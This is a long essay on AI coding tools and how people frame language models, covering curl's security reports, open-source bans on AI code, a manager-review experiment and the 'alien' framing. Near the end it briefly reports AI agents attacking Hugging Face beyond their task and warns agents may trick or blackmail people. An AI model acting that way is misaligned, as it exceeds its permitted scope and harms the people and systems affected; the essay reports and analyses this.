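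Defenders of the models usually respond to bad results by saying newer models have fixed the problem. The essay argues that they said the same about earlier models and were wrong, so nobody should believe them now. Those earlier mistakes are a fair reason to ask for evidence, but a claim made too early can still come true. The records of one well-known project suggest that newer models have fixed the problem for security reports.

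### Reviewers' time

The program curl transfers data and runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its maintainers began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019, and in 2025 they received many machine-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that payments would stop at the end of January 2026. By April, he reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI.

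| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 in total | 15.4% |
| 2025 | about two a week in the first half | under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | about twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Better models may not be the whole explanation. Once curl stopped paying for reports, people had less reason to send in unchecked ones. Curl had also suffered more than comparable projects. Figures from HackerOne, the platform that ran the programme, showed no meaningful rise in reports to Ruby, Node or Rails while curl's were climbing. But in an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend as curl, and a change in curl's rules can't explain it for most of them.

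Report quality recovered, but the maintainers did not get their time back. Out of every 100 reports in 2025, about 5 described real vulnerabilities. In the same length of time in spring 2026, curl would have received about 200 reports, of which roughly 31 were real. The project therefore learned of about six times as many vulnerabilities, but the number of other reports it had to read also rose by more than three-quarters, from about 95 to 169. More of those now describe ordinary bugs, which are worth knowing about but still take work. By May, according to *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day.

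In 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team for at least half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl. In an earlier post, he wrote that the worst reports are the quickest to dismiss, while a long, well-argued report of a nonexistent flaw can take a long time to refute. Better models could therefore make each false report take longer to refute, even as they make false reports rarer.

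The calculation for FrontierCode assumed that the programmer who saves time writing the code also spends time reviewing it. In an open-source project, the contributor saves the time, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, does the review. The output can therefore benefit the contributor even when it takes more of the project's time than it is worth. The GDAL project, which develops a software library for geographic data, first agreed that a human must control any contribution and really understand it. Troxel (2026) recounts in *LLM policy* that the project then moved to a near-ban, with an exception for advanced autocomplete used by people who know what they are doing. The reasons included maintainers' limited time and plausible-looking code with slight errors that are very hard to find.

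### Defects that pass review

Errors that reviewers miss turn up later, when the software is in use. *Let's talk about LLMs* draws on two industry reports that its author chose because advocates of AI coding kept recommending them. DORA, a research programme on how organizations deliver software, found that AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but also with more instability, meaning deployments that needed immediate repair or that teams made only because something had broken. DORA checked whether faster fixes made up for this and found no sign that they did. CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests, reported in 2026 that success rates on main branches, the shared versions of the code, had fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in more than five years. CircleCI recommends 90%. For a team that makes five changes a day, a drop from 90% to 70% means three failures every two days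 instead of one.

Neither report describes a randomized trial, so something other than AI may have caused part of the change. DORA's figures for productivity and code quality also appear to rest on self-reports, which METR's trial gives good reason to distrust. But both reports describe teams producing more changes than their checks can handle.

A defect can get past several layers of checking. Cloudflare, an internet company, used AI agents to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites. One agent reviewed each change, another handled the review comments, and people apparently did some reviewing too. The first public release could not run the basic default application and had many security problems. According to people who reported some of these problems, the process had started from a list of features and brought over the tests for each, but left out some older tests for rare cases,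 including one that checks whether a security component fails safely. The remaining tests passed, so everything looked covered. A better model might have noticed the gap, but another copy of the same model could easily have missed it.

Code can also work and still be hard to maintain. *Some thoughts on LLM coding* describes how a programmer had a model build a small web application step by step and ended up with half a dozen functions that did nearly the same thing, each with a slightly different structure. When asked to tidy them up, the model failed to find what they had in common. The programmer rewrote them by hand in under an hour, in a tenth of the code. This is one person's experience with models from around the start of 2026, but it shows why a team can be pleased with each change and still be unhappy with the program a year later.

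### Copyright and the rules projects have made

Open-source projects can give their code away under a licence only if they have the right to. NetBSD, an open-source operating system, tells its developers not to add "tainted" code, meaning code whose licence and origin they can't vouch for. Since May 2024 it has presumed that any code a language model generates is tainted, and developers need written approval from the core team before adding it.

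NetBSD's rule on AI code allows exceptions. Antipov (2026), in *NetBSD сказала ИИ-коду «нет» и собрала $120 тысяч за месяц*, explains that the concern is the code's provenance rather than its quality. A model trained on enormous amounts of other people's code may reproduce some of it, and nobody can reliably trace the author. Models that write better code wouldn't solve this problem. Developers can still use models for research and other supporting work. Theo de Raadt, who leads the related system OpenBSD, has opposed accepting AI code for a similar reason, while FreeBSD has debated the question for more than a year without reaching a decision.

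Gentoo's ban is broader, since it covers any content created with the help of such tools. The council cited copyright, quality and ethics, and said it could revisit the ban if someone made a case for a tool that raised none of these concerns. It accepted that models can provide good assistance to people who are careful enough, but doubted that the project could rely on everyone being careful.

These bans have stayed in place through two years of rapid improvement in the models. *Which Linux distros have banned AI code?* (Gloor, 2026) confirmed on 30 November that the NetBSD and Gentoo rules still stood, and reported that another distribution, Pop!_OS, also had a ban. *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code* (Sneddon, 2026) reports that the members of Codeberg, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, voted in July to stop hosting software that is mostly AI-generated. In early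 December the website Open Source Says No listed 30 projects with bans, including the video downloader yt-dlp and the browser engine Servo.

Other projects considered the same concerns and decided against a ban. In August 2026 Debian's developers chose a policy of "responsible use", which they preferred to the proposed ban by 287 votes to 115. Contributors may use AI, but they must understand, review and test what they submit, and they are responsible for its quality and legality. The policy doesn't settle who owns generated code, and contributors must keep out anything whose legal status they can't reasonably justify. This is a weaker safeguard than NetBSD's, because an individual can't trace where a model's code came from any better than a project can.

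### Lost skill

Rules like Debian's depend on people who can tell good code from bad, and some critics fear that using models will leave fewer of them. *Some thoughts on LLM coding* quotes a study by Anthropic which found that AI use impaired people's conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, without saving much time on average. People need these skills to supervise a model. The programmer who quotes the study has reservations about its design and treats it as one data point, though it matches what they see in heavy users around them. The backers of Debian's proposed ban worried that new contributors who leave packaging to a model would never learn how packaging works, and so couldn't take over when an experienced developer burns out.

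Better models don't obviously help here and may make things worse. When a model often fails, its user has to read and repair the code, which provides some practice. As failures become rarer, people get less practice, and the remaining errors are likely to be those that take the most skill to find. A team can counter this by having people write some code themselves. Sakkinen recommends at least one day a week without the tools.

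### Refusal however good the output

Ryabitsev-Prime opened a discussion by saying that models had gone from producing junk to code that was "not bad", and asked critics to stop dismissing it all as slop. Several critics replied that quality wasn't their main objection. One would oppose models even if their output were perfect and using them were paid work. Another had ethical, economic, environmental and educational objections that no improvement in the models could meet. This critic thought that opponents who lead with complaints about slop would lose the argument over code, because those complaints were increasingly out of date.

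These critics are right that better output doesn't answer their objections. A higher score on FrontierCode directly answers someone who says the code is too poor to merge. It only partly answers someone worried about harm, since better code has fewer defects but may also bring more reports to read and less practice for programmers. It has no bearing on whether companies should have trained their models on other people's work, or on the load that their data-collecting programs put on public websites. Automated downloads made parts of Debian's infrastructure unreachable, for example. In *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, Stenberg (2026) values the tools for finding bugs but lists energy use, licensing and scraping among their drawbacks.

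But these objections also rest on facts that people can check. The environmental case depends on how much energy the models use and where that energy comes from. The Debian proposal that called climate damage a deal-breaker gives no estimate of what Debian's own use would add. Its backers reject the reply that other activities are worse, and they are right that a larger harm elsewhere doesn't excuse a smaller one. But a project that wants to reduce its emissions still needs the comparison to know where to start.

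The economic objection is about dependence on a few companies. Ryabitsev-Prime, who defends the tools, guesses that a $99 subscription costs more than $2,000 to provide, and worries about an industry that relies on these companies for code it doesn't have time to understand. If prices rise to cover the costs, teams that can no longer work without a model will have to pay. Models that run on people's own machines would reduce this dependence, but Ryabitsev-Prime considers them unusable for serious work.

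Some programmers refuse to use models because they think the models are already very capable. They expect further progress to bring more fraud, more errors in work that matters and fewer jobs, and they want to slow that progress so that courts, employers and maintainers have time to adapt. *An AI Haters Guide to Code with LLMs* raises many of the same concerns but argues that refusal won't slow progress, because competitors will use whatever makes them more productive. Its author would rather use models for neglected work, such as tests, documentation and making websites accessible to disabled people, and refuses to use them for email, images or art.

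## The view that a language model is like an intern or a colleague

People who use language models need some way of managing them, and a common piece of advice is to manage them like people. In a 2025 study that Fortune (2026) cites, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG found that 76% of executives saw agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. The argument for doing so goes like this:

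1. Models respond to requests in ordinary language roughly as a helpful person would.
2. People know how to get good work from a helpful person who is new to the job. They explain the task, give some background, hand over the work, check it, correct mistakes and hold the person responsible.
3. So people can get good work from a model in the same way.

Models do respond like an intern or a colleague. According to Anthropic's persona selection model, this is because post-training brings out a helpful character the model had already learned to imitate. But a practice that works with people will work with a model only if the model resembles a person in whatever makes that practice work. Correcting an intern is worth the trouble because the intern will remember. Holding people responsible works because they care what happens to them. A model could resemble an intern in one of these ways and not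 the other, so each practice needs its own test.

### From weird intern to forgetful coworker

In 2023 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, advised people to onboard AI as they would an intern. An intern can do useful work but needs instructions and checking, so the comparison discourages people from dismissing a chatbot or believing everything it writes.

In *Notes from my appearance on the Software Misadventures Podcast*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes a language model as a "weird intern" who has memorized the documentation for every programming language, is a wild conspiracy theorist and always believes it is right. Most real interns have read little of the documentation and are aware of how little they have read. The word "intern" alone would therefore lead readers to expect the opposite of Willison's description on both points, so the useful predictions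 come mostly from the word "weird".

Mollick gave up the comparison to an intern in November 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). He now thought it made people use AI in "very constrained ways", because the best models of the time were probably much better than any intern, "but also weirder". He instead compared AI to a new coworker with endless patience who begins every conversation with no memory of the earlier ones. This coworker has excellent references, but nobody is quite sure what they can do.

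Comparing a model to a colleague instead of an intern drops the assumption that it is good only for junior work, which has become steadily less accurate. Nobody would expect an intern to disprove a conjecture of Erdős. The comparison also comes with warnings about memory and against relying on the model's reputation. With so many exceptions, it is close to the alien framing.

*The LLM Is Not a Junior Engineer*, an essay from April 2026, rejects even the modest versions of this view. It accepts that thinking of models as interns is better than thinking of them as gods, but objects that the comparison still treats a model as a kind of person and so makes it seem more capable and reliable than it is. The essay argues that a model has no long-term memory and doesn't learn from what it does. It also calls the comparison an insult to junior engineers, which may be a good reason to avoid it but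 doesn't show how models behave.

The essay instead suggests a combination of Amelia Bedelia, a housemaid in children's books who takes every instruction literally, and Leonard Shelby of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and depends on written notes. Shelby is a good match for a model with fixed weights. Amelia Bedelia is a weaker match in 2026, when a coding agent can repair a game after being told little more than that it crashed. Although the essay argues against treating models as people, it calls the model "he" and compares it to two people. Analogies with people are hard to avoid, so it is more useful to know which parts of them to trust than to reject them.

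### Briefing and context

The advice to explain the task and supply background is sound, because a model that lacks the relevant facts can only guess at them. In Willison's example, a prompt asking for a database query may need to include the full layout of the database and three sample answers. A new colleague would need much the same information.

But a colleague also learns a lot that nobody explains, by overhearing conversations and watching what gets praised. According to *The LLM Is Not a Junior Engineer*, a model won't know the company's values, its general approach to architecture and testing, or its long-term plans for the product unless they are in its notes. An agent that can search the company's files can find only the parts that someone wrote down. Someone who briefs a model the way they would brief a colleague who has worked there for two years will therefore leave out too much.

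People also test instructions for a model differently from instructions for a colleague. A colleague will usually do much the same work from any clear explanation of a task, but small changes of wording can alter what a model does. Willison considered telling which of two prompts was better the hardest part of writing them, and in 2024 he still had no great way of doing it. A user can run each version of a prompt fifty times and compare the results, which no manager does with an intern. The people Willison thought were doing the most sophisticated work had built their own systems for making such comparisons.

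### Delegation and review

Spinellis says in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* that delegating to an AI agent resembles delegating to people. In both cases, someone hands over work without watching every step and has to decide how much to check afterwards.

People delegate work for two different reasons. A senior programmer gives work to a junior one to save time, and could judge the result or do the job alone. The same programmer hires a lawyer to do a job they can neither do nor judge, and trusts the work because lawyers have qualifications, reputations and insurance, and can lose their licences. Willison delegates code to a model for the first reason, and knows how to test it and quickly spots mistakes. Willison has also pasted terms of service into a model and asked if anything looked dodgy, but would never base a life-altering decision on the answer. The intern comparison fits this caution,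 since few people would rely on an intern's legal advice if they couldn't check it.

Review can fail even in the reviewer's own field. Claude once wrote test code for Willison and invented a wrong way of loading an extension for the database SQLite. Willison didn't catch the mistake and reported a bug in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tests, saying that its Windows version of Python couldn't load SQLite extensions. He had to withdraw the report, and admitted that Python and SQLite were "my bread and butter".

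Managers normally check a new employee's work closely at first, then check less as good results accumulate. This makes sense if the employee's mistakes come from inexperience and show up mainly on new or difficult tasks. Models' mistakes follow a different pattern, so a run of successes is weaker evidence that the model will do the next task well.

Better models can make careful review harder to sustain. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that companies may find it harder and more expensive to motivate reviewers as AI becomes more reliable. A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose that careful checking costs a reviewer effort worth c, that a proportion q of documents contain an error, and that the company pays a bonus b for each error found. Careful checking is worth the reviewer's while only if

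qb > c

so the bonus has to be more than c/q. If errors fall from one document in ten to one in a hundred, the company must offer a bonus ten times as large to get the same care. Paying a salary instead doesn't solve the problem, because a reviewer who finds nothing for weeks looks the same whether they are reading carefully or not.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* reaches a related result with a mathematical model of a worker who decides how much to delegate and how much to check. Tiny differences in workers' ability to check can lead to sharply different behaviour. Some rational workers delegate more and check less than their employer would like, even though the AI has become better at the task. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that workers can check less without anyone mistaking a language model for a person.

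### Learning from correction

A correction often works within a conversation. Willison found that typing "Do better" could produce better code. But the correction doesn't affect later conversations unless software has saved it.

Mollick's comparison to a coworker who forgets everything no longer fits many coding agents. According to *The LLM Is Not a Junior Engineer*, these agents write notes to a memory file and read them back at later steps. Some later summarize the notes, which can distort or lose information. Others start again with a fresh agent, which may repeat the previous agent's mistakes unless someone intervenes.

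Notes can improve an agent's performance, as in the *Learning on the Job* experiments, but they preserve only what a person or the agent thought to write down. A file of rules is therefore a poorer record of two years in a job than a person's memory is. *Same person, different context, different needs*, a 2026 commentary on AI in business, overstates the forgetting when it calls most agent tools "basically amnesiac" because they don't pick up the rules of thumb that make experienced people valuable.

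The agent also has to process its notes each time it uses them. An agent that takes 200 steps and reads 5,000 tokens of notes at each one will process a million tokens of notes in a single task, which is one reason to keep them short. But every copy of the model can read the same file. If a team's agents keep using an outdated function, one line in the notes can correct all of them the same day, whereas twenty interns would each have to learn the change. People can therefore expect improvement, but it comes from maintaining the notes, which someone busy correcting the agent in conversation may neglect.

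### Admitting ignorance

Managers rely on new employees to say when a task is beyond them. A model may not do so, and in 2024 Willison regarded overconfidence as one of the main features of the weird intern. The invented SQLite code looked as plausible as correct code. Newer models may express doubt more often, but that helps a reviewer only if they express it about the answers that turn out to be wrong. A team can check this by recording how often the model makes mistakes without expressing doubt. Until it has done so, the team shouldn't assume that the model has understood a task because it asked no questions, as a manager might with an intern who usually asks.

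### An experiment with an employee called ALEX-3

The objection that calling a model a colleague makes people trust it too much is a claim about people, so researchers can test it without settling what a model is like. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested it on managers in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Emma Wiles, of Boston University, had heard two human resources executives tell a conference that treating AI agents like real employees would raise productivity. She then worked with three researchers from BCG to study how the practice affects the people who check the work.

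In a survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, 31% said that their leaders described AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said that their organization listed AI agents on its organization chart or a similar chart of who does what. Some of these agents have names and job descriptions. A manager at one company told the researchers, "We call it Scout".

About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents. The documents were the same for everyone in a field, but the researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of who had drafted them:

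- an AI tool that the manager had used
- ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to the manager
- Alex, a human employee who reported to the manager

The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors, with recall R, the share of the errors that the manager flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A manager who finds four of ten errors and wrongly flags two correct passages has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 score of 0.50. Missed errors and false alarms both lower the F1 score.

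The researchers also asked whether managers wanted someone else to review the documents. Nearly everyone did when asking couldn't lose them any reward tickets, so the researchers added a second version of the question. In that version, managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Managers also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organization's leaders and the AI system.

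Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The average F1 score was 0.48 for work attributed to an AI tool, and the other two labels changed it by less than 0.01. The effects appeared only among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on a chart. The figures in this table come from the March 2026 draft of the paper:

| Measure | "AI tool" label, organizations that list agents | Change with "AI employee" label, same organizations | Change with "AI employee" label, other organizations |
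|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Errors caught | 37% | −7 points | +2 points |
| Asked for a further review at a price | 50% | +22 points | −3 points |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 51% | −9 points | about +1 point |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points | +2 points |

Relative to their starting values, the F1 score fell by about 16% and requests for review rose by about 44%. Wiles and colleagues released the paper on 1 July, and Dunham (2026) reports the same 16% from that version in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Heil's (2026) blog post *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, named after the paper, describes a later version in which the fall is 17%.

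Managers did not simply treat ALEX-3 like a person. Managers at organizations that list agents reviewed documents no worse when they believed a human employee, rather than a tool, had written them, and if anything they asked for fewer further reviews. Wiles and colleagues conclude that AI employees occupy a "hybrid position", in which managers treat them neither like tools nor like human workers.

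### How much the subgroup result can support

When an experiment finds no overall effect, researchers can usually find some subgroup in which the treatment seems to have worked, so subgroup results deserve suspicion. Heil notes that this split was not the primary one the researchers had registered before the experiment, and that some of the estimates are noisy. The draft doesn't include the number of managers in the group. If the 23% from the survey also applied to the 813 people in the experiment, there were fewer than 190 managers, or about 60 for each label.

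The AI employee label's effect on the F1 score was 0.084 less favourable in organizations that list agents than in others, with a standard error of 0.039. The 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be trivial or about twice the estimate. The result for requests for review is firmer. The results for shifts in responsibility are weaker, and significant only at the 10% level.

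The researchers could assign labels at random but could not randomly decide which companies list AI agents. Companies that do are larger on average, and their managers use AI more. The researchers checked whether daily AI use, company size or the technology industry could account for the pattern. None of them did, though some other difference might. The managers affected didn't think of themselves as careless. In the survey, 66% of managers at organizations that list agents said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% elsewhere.

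The labels also differed in more than the word "employee". Finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool and had drafted the documents themselves with it. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. Some of them may have reviewed its work less carefully because six months is a reasonable record, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the human Alex had also been there for six months and reviews of Alex's work didn't get worse.

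According to the draft, most managers had caught fewer than half of the errors, so asking for another review was usually the right decision under the rules of the experiment. Wiles criticized the additional requests, telling Dunham that managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road". In organizations that list agents, managers checked less well under the AI employee label, but the label also made them about 17 points more likely to choose correctly between asking and not asking. The experiment didn't include the second review, so it can't show whether the final documents would have been better or worse.

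The result is good enough to justify an easy precaution, but not to estimate how many errors a company will miss if it gives its agent a name. It also concerns office documents rather than code. For most managers, the label hardly mattered compared with the difficulty of the task, since they missed more than half of the errors no matter who had supposedly made them.

### Where the figure of 18% comes from

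Many people will have heard of this experiment through a more dramatic figure. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) reported in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a May Harvard Business Review article, that managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. All but one of the article’s authors also worked on the paper. O’Donnell (2026) repeated the 18% figure in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*.

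The two percentages are probably compatible, most likely because they describe different measures. The 16% is the fall in the F1 score, which depends on false alarms as well as errors caught. The share of errors caught fell by 7.1 points from 37%, a drop of about 19%, and small changes in the analysis between versions could explain a figure of 18%.

More seriously, BCG's summary of the article gives the 18% as a result from a study of more than 1,200 managers without mentioning that there was no significant effect overall, or that the fall occurred only in organizations that list AI agents on their organization charts. Another summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, on the website of BCG's research institute, also omits this. A manager whose company doesn't list agents would reasonably conclude that the figure applies to them, although the experiment found no such effect in companies like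 theirs.

Accounts of the experiment also differ on morale. Fortune (2026) reports that managers in the AI employee group were 7% more worried about AI replacing them and had 10% less trust in how their company would use it. The March draft found no effect of the label on worries about job security. In the survey, managers did worry more where leaders described AI as a teammate, but those companies may differ in many other ways. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports that one manager told the researchers that putting AI on the chart was the way to make people feel easily replaceable.

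### Who answers for a mistake

Wiles and colleagues describe an "accountability wedge", a gap between who people think is responsible for a mistake and who can actually face the consequences. A manager they interviewed said the company wouldn't give its AI a bad performance review or withhold a bonus, but also that an error was "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass reports that people at another company ask of an agent named Kevin, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?", so nobody has to answer for the error there either.

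In The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles's explanation is that managers feel responsible for the people under them and the tools they use, but not for an AI employee, which they can regard as the concern of the technical team or the executives who wanted it. Wiles compared this to naming a spreadsheet. People who make an error in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they call the spreadsheet Steve, they may start to blame Steve.

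Holding people responsible is useful partly because it changes what they do. An intern whose mistake lost the company a customer has a reason to be more careful next week, and so does the manager who approved the work. A reprimand to a model only adds text to its context window. That may improve the rest of the conversation, but the company can't dock the model's pay or recover damages from it, and dismissing it wouldn't change how it behaves in future. As Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, told Fortune, "there can't actually be accountability for an AI". Only the people who chose the model, wrote its instructions, approved its work or sold it can respond to consequences.

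Programmers seem to have been clearer than some office managers about who is responsible for an agent's work. *The LLM Is Not a Junior Engineer* warns that if an agent goes wrong because of its notes, other developers will blame whoever wrote them. Debian's policy likewise makes contributors responsible for whatever they submit. In both cases everyone can see who ran the agent. An agent listed on an organization chart seems to act on its own, although someone must have set it up. In May 2026, Willison argued that whether it is acceptable to leave code unread depends on who would suffer from a bug. Willison is happy for people to build tools for themselves without reading the code, but calls it "grossly irresponsible" to do so with software for others.

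Some management advice still recommends the opposite of what Kropp and colleagues suggest. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) advises companies to treat agents less like new technology and more like employees, partly because this should make people more willing to adopt them. The experiment found no increase in managers' wish to adopt AI, but this is weak evidence against Fuller because about 90% of managers already wanted to adopt it when the documents came from a "tool", which left little room for an increase.

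The two sides agree on most practical measures. Fuller recommends defined roles, clear limits, regular evaluation and human responsibility for oversight. Wiles and colleagues want every agent to have a named human owner, minimum standards of review for important decisions, and further review that adds to careful checking instead of replacing it. A company can do all of this without giving the agent a human name or showing it on the organization chart as someone's direct report.

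## What it means to call a language model alien

Mollick stopped comparing AI to an intern because the best models had become more capable and weirder. People who call a model alien start from much the same observation. But everything differs from a person in some way, so the word is uninformative unless the writer specifies the difference. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) describes writers applying it to capabilities, goals and ideas, and adds a meaning that concerns concepts inside the model. For engineers, it is more useful to separate five claims, because any one of them could be true of a model without the others, and each needs its own test.

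### Five senses of the word

A model is alien in **origin** if it was produced in an importantly different way from human minds. Shanahan (2024) points out in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* that people learn language by dealing with other speakers in a world they share, while a language model has no body and learned from text. The claim would be false if the two processes were much the same, for example if children learned to speak mainly by predicting words, and from similar data. The data at least are clearly different, since no child reads trillions of words. So the claim is probably true, but it is about a model's history and doesn't predict any behaviour by itself.

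A model is alien in its **profile of abilities** if the tasks it fails are not the ones people fail. What counts here is the order of the tasks and not the overall level. Suppose that people and two models attempt four tasks, with these invented failure rates:

| Task | People | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1% | 35% |
| B | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| C | 50% | 15% | 20% |
| D | 80% | 40% | 4% |

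Both models fail 15% of the time on average, so a benchmark that reports only the average would rate them equally. To compare their profiles with the human one, we can rank the tasks from easiest to hardest for each and calculate the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's two ranks. Model X has the same order as people, which gives ρ = 1. For model Y, ρ is −0.4. Someone who watches model Y succeed at task D, which defeats most people, and therefore trusts it with task A will be disappointed about a third of the time. If a model's ρ stayed close to 1 over a wide range of tasks that nobody had picked to make a point, the claim that its profile is alien would be false.

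In the third sense, a model is alien if it makes different mistakes from people, even if it fails exactly as often as they do on every task. In a 2025 interview quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described using coding agents on nanochat, a program with an unusual structure. He said the agents kept misunderstanding the code because they had absorbed the typical ways of doing things on the internet, which he wasn't following. A good programmer might make the same mistake on their first day on the project, but would be less likely to keep repeating it. One test would be to collect wrong answers to the same tasks from people and from a model, remove obvious signs of who wrote them, and ask experienced reviewers to sort them by source. If the reviewers do no better than chance, the model's errors are not alien. The result matters to reviewers in practice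 because they learned where to look for mistakes by reading other people's work.

A model is alien in its **internal workings** if it reaches an answer by a different kind of computation from a person who gives the same answer. Shanahan argues that the text of a conversation is compatible with many characters at every point, and that sampling selects among them as the conversation goes on, so a chatbot doesn't play a single character fixed from the start. If an engineer runs a model ten times from the midpoint of a detective story, the butler may be guilty in six versions and the doctor in four. A human novelist may also be undecided at that point, but nobody can restart a novelist from the same state of mind. To refute the claim that a model's workings are alien, researchers would have to match the internal states that drive its answers with those that drive a person's. Pierucci and colleagues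 offer the strongest version of the claim, as a possibility to investigate and not as a finding, when they suggest that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

Finally, a model is alien in its **goals** if it pursues something, or weighs one aim against another, in a way that human motives can't explain. Pachocki gives a possible example from 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone at OpenAI intending it. The agents kept to a rule against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), but took other actions outside the scope of their task and against the spirit of values OpenAI had taught them in other settings. A person with scruples about deceiving a company's staff would usually also have scruples about attacking its systems.

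To test whether a language model's goals are alien, researchers could give two groups of people a statement of the values that developers tried to teach it. One group would use the statement to predict the model's choices in unfamiliar situations, and the other would use it to predict the choices of a person who sincerely holds those values. If both groups did equally well, the model's goals would not be alien. The persona selection model gives some reason to expect this result, since it implies that the assistant's aims make sense in roughly human terms. On the rival "Shoggoth" view, named after a shapeless monster in horror fiction, an agent with inscrutable goals of its own is acting the part of the assistant.

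### Opaque, superhuman, hostile and conscious

The word "alien" also suggests things that none of these claims implies, such as that nobody can tell how the system works. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that biological neural networks are black boxes too. People don't regard their relatives as alien just because they can't trace the neurons in their relatives' brains. A model could also be alien in its internal workings even if researchers knew a lot about how it works. Pierucci and colleagues describe a case in which researchers locate a pattern of activity inside a model, measure when it occurs and find out what changes when they alter it, yet have no words for what it represents.

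A model can be superhuman without being alien. Model X in the table outperforms people at every task but has exactly the human profile, so a manager could delegate to it as they would to a person and get better results than expected. A model could also be worse than people at nearly everything and have a very strange profile.

The word "alien" suggests hostility mostly because of films. A creature can be very unlike us and bear us no ill will, as octopuses do, and human enemies can be hostile for motives we understand. Pachocki warns that some AI agents will pursue their own objectives by bargaining with people, tricking them or blackmailing them. These would be serious dangers, but people use the same tactics, so there is nothing alien about them.

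Calling a language model an alien "mind" or "intelligence" can easily suggest that it is conscious. The computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed in 1984 that people should think about a "space of possible minds". According to Ball (2022) in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman wanted people to compare in detail what different systems can and can't do, instead of dividing things into those with minds and those without. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, asks how consciousness is distributed through this space, and tends to think that human-level intelligence doesn't require it. Aspects of consciousness that occur together in people could also occur separately in a machine. For example, an AI might be aware of its surroundings but have no emotions and be unable to suffer.

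We can picture the space as a map with one axis for likeness to humans and another for capacity for consciousness. An octopus is far from us on the first axis but probably not at the bottom of the second. A report for the British government found that octopuses met seven of its eight criteria for sentience, and Parliament recognised them as sentient in a 2022 law. Chatbots are hard to place on the first axis because, according to Shanahan, their behaviour is very human-like on the surface but what goes on underneath is "radically exotic". Their place on the second axis is disputed, and evidence that their abilities are unlike ours doesn't settle the dispute.

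Sloman's picture is also a reason not to ask how alien a model is overall. He expected the space of possible minds to have many divisions and extremes, and to be "not one-dimensional, like a spectrum". A model may write a polite email almost exactly as a person would but handle a long debugging session as no person would, and there is no sensible way to average the two.

### Visitors, ghosts and alien minds

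An early version of the alien view predates ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski compares the arrival of language models to that of a space alien who can suddenly talk with us in an eerily human way. He considers only one thing clear, that the models aren't human, though he adds that they are superhuman at extracting information from text. He is claiming that they have an alien origin and, more loosely, an unusual mix of abilities.

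Sejnowski tried to explain why people who had talked to GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA formed such different opinions of them. He suggested that a model may act as a mirror, so that a thoughtful questioner gets thoughtful replies and a conversation reveals at least as much about the questioner as about the model. This fits poorly with the image of an alien visitor, who would presumably have the same character whoever asked the questions. A team could test the suggestion by having ten engineers describe the same bug in their own words and measuring how much the quality of the model's repair depends on who wrote the description.

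In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) says more about where the strangeness comes from. He is responding to a podcast interview with Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher who wants machines to learn from their own experience of the world, as animals do, and dislikes language models' reliance on a finite stock of human text. Karpathy replies that animals don't start from nothing either. A baby zebra can run within minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it had to discover running by moving its muscles at random. Evolution has already supplied most of the skill. Developers can't repeat evolution, but they can give a network a starting point by pretraining it on the internet. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". In his view, the result is a ghost rather than an animal, an imperfect replica distilled from humanity's documents.

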